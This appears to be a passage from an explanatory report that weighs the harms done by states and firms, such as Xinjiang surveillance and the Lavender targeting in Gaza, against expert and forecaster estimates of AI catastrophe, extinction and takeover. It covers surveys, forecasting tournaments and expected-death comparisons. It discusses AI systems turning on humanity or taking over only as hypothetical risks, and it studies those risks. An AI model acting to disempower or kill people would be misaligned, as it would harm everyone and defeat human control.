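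Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app connected to the platform and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the neighbours, as suspicious. Researchers usually estimate that China interned a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Much of the platform seems to have applied fairly simple rules to large amounts of data, so repression on this scale did not require advanced AI.

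Israel's army used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of a sample had found it wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean about 3,700 errors if the rate held for the whole list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Officers also said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked.

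The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war by the end of 2025, but no one has established how many resulted from Lavender's list.

It is hard to say how much of the harm in either case was due to AI. Stalin's police needed no computers to arrest huge numbers of people, and Israel would have bombed Gaza without Lavender. But these systems let officials choose targets much faster than they could investigate them. If the officers' account is accurate, people still approved each strike in Gaza but had almost no time to find a reason to refuse, which weakens a check that has sometimes restrained states.

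### How much a small toll can tell us

The lawsuits known by the end of 2025 involved seven suicides, and tobacco kills that many people about every half-minute. Lawsuits surely miss some cases. But even if chatbots had raised the suicide rate among 800 million users by 10%, they would cause about 7,200 deaths a year, roughly a thousandth of tobacco's toll. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have killed anyone. States and firms have therefore done far more harm than AI so far, and states deliberately carried out the worst of the harm that involved AI.

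This record is short, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. A four-year study of the first mass-market cigarettes would have found almost none of the lung cancer they later caused. AI systems have also changed much faster than cigarettes did. The agents of July 2026 could do things that no model could do in 2022, so the good record of earlier models is weak evidence that these agents are safe.

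The lack of a takeover so far is even weaker evidence, because both sides expected it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually take over. If it will, there was perhaps a 99% chance of seeing no takeover by 2026, since the systems were still too weak. If it never will, the chance was 100%. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a quiet four years is:

(0.20 × 0.99) / (0.20 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.198

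The estimate falls only from 20% to 19.8%. It would have to fall to about 11% for someone who had thought that a takeover, if one ever happened, had a 50% chance of happening by 2026.

The record of observed harms is stronger evidence against predictions about AI of the same period than against predictions about later AI. For example, many people warned that AI-generated propaganda would overwhelm the 2024 elections, which were held in countries with about half the world's population. Researchers who looked for such an effect found little sign of it.

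## Expert surveys, forecasts and expected harm

There are no past AI takeovers to count, so researchers can't estimate the risk of one the way insurers estimate the risk of a house fire. They have tried three other methods. They survey experts and report the median, the middle estimate when the answers are put in order. They hold forecasting tournaments, in which people argue about their forecasts and the organisers later score the ones that have come due. They also split an argument into premises, give each premise a probability and multiply the probabilities.

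### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In one question, it asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version is limited to cases in which people can't control advanced AI systems, and a third to the next 100 years. Each person answers one version, chosen at random.

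*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and used three versions of a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction. The median answer was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second, which asked only about extinction caused by losing control of AI. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction caused by losing control can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in any way, including loss of control.

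AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median for the first version had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a reply, so the results could be skewed if worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. That year, researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. Other biases may remain. For example, the survey probably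 includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

The respondents also gave a single number for extinction and disempowerment together, so it is unclear which outcome they were worried about. AI Impacts says some of their written comments suggest that extinction makes up only a small part of that number.

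### How the question and the audience change the answer

In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect of wording. They gave one group the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is fairly convincing when applied to AI researchers, who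 are used to working with probabilities, but less so when applied to the general public.

Definitions of catastrophe also vary. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in costs. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance each if nothing much changed. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction.

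Who is surveyed can matter as much as the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question very similar to AI Impacts' to people attending a talk about AI at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who aren't worried about AI are less likely to attend such a talk.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learnt from text that included the published surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond those surveys.

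In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is one researcher's judgement, and others who know these systems well disagree. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists personal estimates as high as Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, while Yann LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, says anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

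### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Both groups made forecasts, argued about them in teams for months, and could then revise them.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

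The institute later brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the typical pair was 22.7 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The forecasters looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, might bring them closer, but they could expect the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of their disagreement seems to concern later events, or basic assumptions about how societies respond to danger.

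The Forecasting Research Institute's newest results come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. The table combines figures from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and from *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
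| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The gap between the groups is much smaller than in 2022 because the experts' figure is lower. The two projects recruited different experts, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the experts gave 62%. Some panellists thought that disasters of this size would lead governments to act before AI could kill hundreds of millions.

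The likelihood of rapid progress is harder to estimate. The institute once reported that experts gave it a 23% chance by 2030. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after a critic pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would describe progress as rapid in 2030. An expert could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

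These forecasts cover more than AI takeover. Panellists imagined AI systems turning on humanity, but also AI helping to create a pathogen or provoking a nuclear war. One wrote that the most plausible routes to so many deaths would probably involve human decisions. Some of the experts' 5% is therefore a forecast about what states and terrorists will do with AI.

### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith gave the six premises of his takeover argument probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the premises can produce an increase of that size. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 60% would give about 12%.

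*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes that reviewers using the same premises reached very different conclusions. Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Soares's was more than 77%. Splitting the argument into premises helps people see where they disagree, but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

The number of premises can also affect the result. Suppose someone dislikes extreme answers and tends to give any plausible premise 80%. Six premises, as in Carlsmith's argument, then give an overall probability of 26%, but three would give 51% and ten would give 11%. In principle the number shouldn't matter, because if a premise is split in two, each half should be more probable than the original, but it is hard to adjust for this by intuition.

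The bias can also go the other way. Soares thinks that many things have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. If the same person gives six such things an 80% chance each, the estimated risk of catastrophe is 74%. The same cautious habit gives a risk of only 26% when the six items are steps to disaster instead of steps to safety.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, uses the probabilities of other events that AI might resemble instead of arguing from premises. Some of these risks recur every year, while others occur only once, such as when someone first builds a new technology. A 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 7% over 75 years, but a one-time 0.1% risk stays at 0.1%, so the estimate depends on which kind of event AI most resembles.

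### The forecasters' record

Predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. More recently, experts have tended to expect too little. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–13 poll whose median answer for human-level AI was already between 2040 and 2050.

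The 2022 tournament is a better test because some of its questions can now be answered. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but both groups badly underestimated progress.

The experts could be good at predicting what AI will do in mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions, it found no clear link between a person's accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

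Experts' past underestimates of AI progress do matter in one respect, because the 2026 panel thought AI five times as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress was rapid as if it was slow. If they have underestimated progress again, their overall figure of 5% is too low by their own reasoning.

### How likely would extinction have to be?

Suppose states killed 200 million people in the twentieth century, a round figure somewhat below Rummel's disputed total. An event that killed all 8.2 billion people now alive would match that in expected deaths if its probability were 200 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 2.4%. If the event killed only a share *s* of humanity, the matching probability would be:

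200 million / (8.2 billion × s)

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.2 billion | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 4.9% |
| 25% | 2.05 billion | 9.8% |
| 10% | 820 million | 24% |

The share of people killed matters a lot because a catastrophe could fall well short of extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, an AI that destroyed civilisation would still need another way to kill the survivors, because people live all over the world and don't all depend equally on modern infrastructure.

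The 2026 panel's 5% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity means between 41 million and 410 million expected deaths, a range too wide to show whether AI passes the threshold. The 2022 tournament is more useful here because participants forecast extinction separately. The experts' 3% chance of extinction means 246 million expected deaths. Their 9% chance of an event short of extinction that kills at least 820 million people adds at least 74 million, for a total of at least 320 million. The superforecasters' total is between 45 million and 175 million. AI is therefore a bigger danger than a repeat of the twentieth century on the experts' figures, but a smaller one on the superforecasters' figures.

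AI Impacts' median of 10% includes both extinction and disempowerment that kills no one. Extinction would have to make up about a quarter of that 10% to reach the 2.4% threshold.

This comparison understates the harm from states because it leaves out nuclear war. The superforecasters of 2022 gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The next table adds the expected deaths from such a war to another 200 million deaths caused by states this century. It also includes a quarter of the deaths that tobacco would cause by 2100 at its present rate, as a rough estimate of the share caused by firms.

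| Institutional harm | Expected deaths | Matching probability of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| States repeat the twentieth century | 200 million | 2.4% |
| Plus nuclear war that kills 820 million | 233 million | 2.8% |
| Or plus nuclear war that kills 5 billion | 400 million | 4.9% |
| The 400 million plus a quarter of tobacco deaths | 530 million | 6.5% |

The figures in the first row could be much too low or too high. About three billion people were alive in an average year of the twentieth century, so if states killed the same share of today's population, the toll would be nearly 550 million and the matching probability 6.7%. But states have killed far fewer people in recent decades than they did in the mid-twentieth century. If they killed 50 million this century, the matching probability would be only 0.6%, excluding nuclear war.

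In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. AI experts thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to do either. In 2026, the median expert on the new panel attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses slowly, and about 67% if it progresses rapidly. The rest includes the risk from natural pandemics and other dangers as well as from states.

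### Objections to deciding this way

Multiplying deaths by probabilities can give absurd results when the number of deaths is enormous and the probability is tiny. If we follow Parfit and count the people who would have lived in the future, the loss might be 10 million billion lives, assuming a billion people are alive at a time for another billion years. The matching probability would then fall from 2.4% to one in 50 million. Even Thorstad's one in five million is ten times that. The decision would depend on whether the chance of an unprecedented event is one in five million or one in five billion, and no one can tell which it is.

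Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives in return. You don't believe the promise, but if you give it even a tiny probability, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Anyone could use this argument, because a bigger promise makes up for a lower probability.

The usual reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* records an exchange in which one side argues that reasonable uncertainty must leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic answers that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for each should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence. The critic is right that ignorance alone doesn't justify 1%, but rapid progress in AI is evidence of the kind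 the critic asks for, at least about when superintelligence might arrive, though not about whether it would kill anyone. The objection is also much weaker if we count only people alive now, because the matching probability is then a few per cent, which is around the level many forecasters give.

Those forecasters disagree widely, however, and the result depends on how we combine their answers. Suppose nine people put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%. The median, 0.1%, is far below the 2.4% threshold, but the mean, 5.1%, is well above it because of one person's answer. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, use the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers, though neither it nor the ordinary mean is obviously correct. They combined estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6%, while the ordinary mean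 would be 4.3%.

Another objection is that we shouldn't neglect people who are certainly dying now for the sake of a speculative danger. Expected harm also measures only the size of a problem, not how much anyone can do about it. Suppose one programme will prevent 10,000 deaths from smoking, and another, at the same cost, will cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. The second saves 8,200 lives in expectation, so the first is slightly better, even if AI is the larger danger overall. We could also check in ten years whether fewer people smoked, but we might never know whether the second programme had reduced the risk of extinction.

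This is a good reason to fund things that clearly work, but it doesn't justify ignoring every uncertain danger. Waiting for proof that asbestos and leaded petrol were dangerous caused serious harm, and proof that something causes extinction would come too late to prevent it.

Acting on a mistaken fear also does harm. New Humanist warns that frightened governments in democracies may use emergency powers and suspend freedoms, which would add to the danger from states. The 2026 panel's experts thought that, if AI progress is rapid, there is roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. A count of deaths would not include the loss of freedoms or a change to authoritarian rule.

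### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Some critics argue that talk of AI doom draws attention away from existing harms, such as job losses and environmental damage. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic risk, others described its immediate harms, and others its benefits.

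The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

These large experiments are good evidence that worrying more about one thing doesn't have to mean worrying less about another. But they measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Money and parliamentary time are also more limited than worry. A minister who spends a year on a law about superintelligence may have no time for one about automated benefit decisions, and a survey of the public can't show whether that happens.

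AI researchers can worry about manipulation and catastrophe at the same time. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The median AI Impacts respondent still put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10%.
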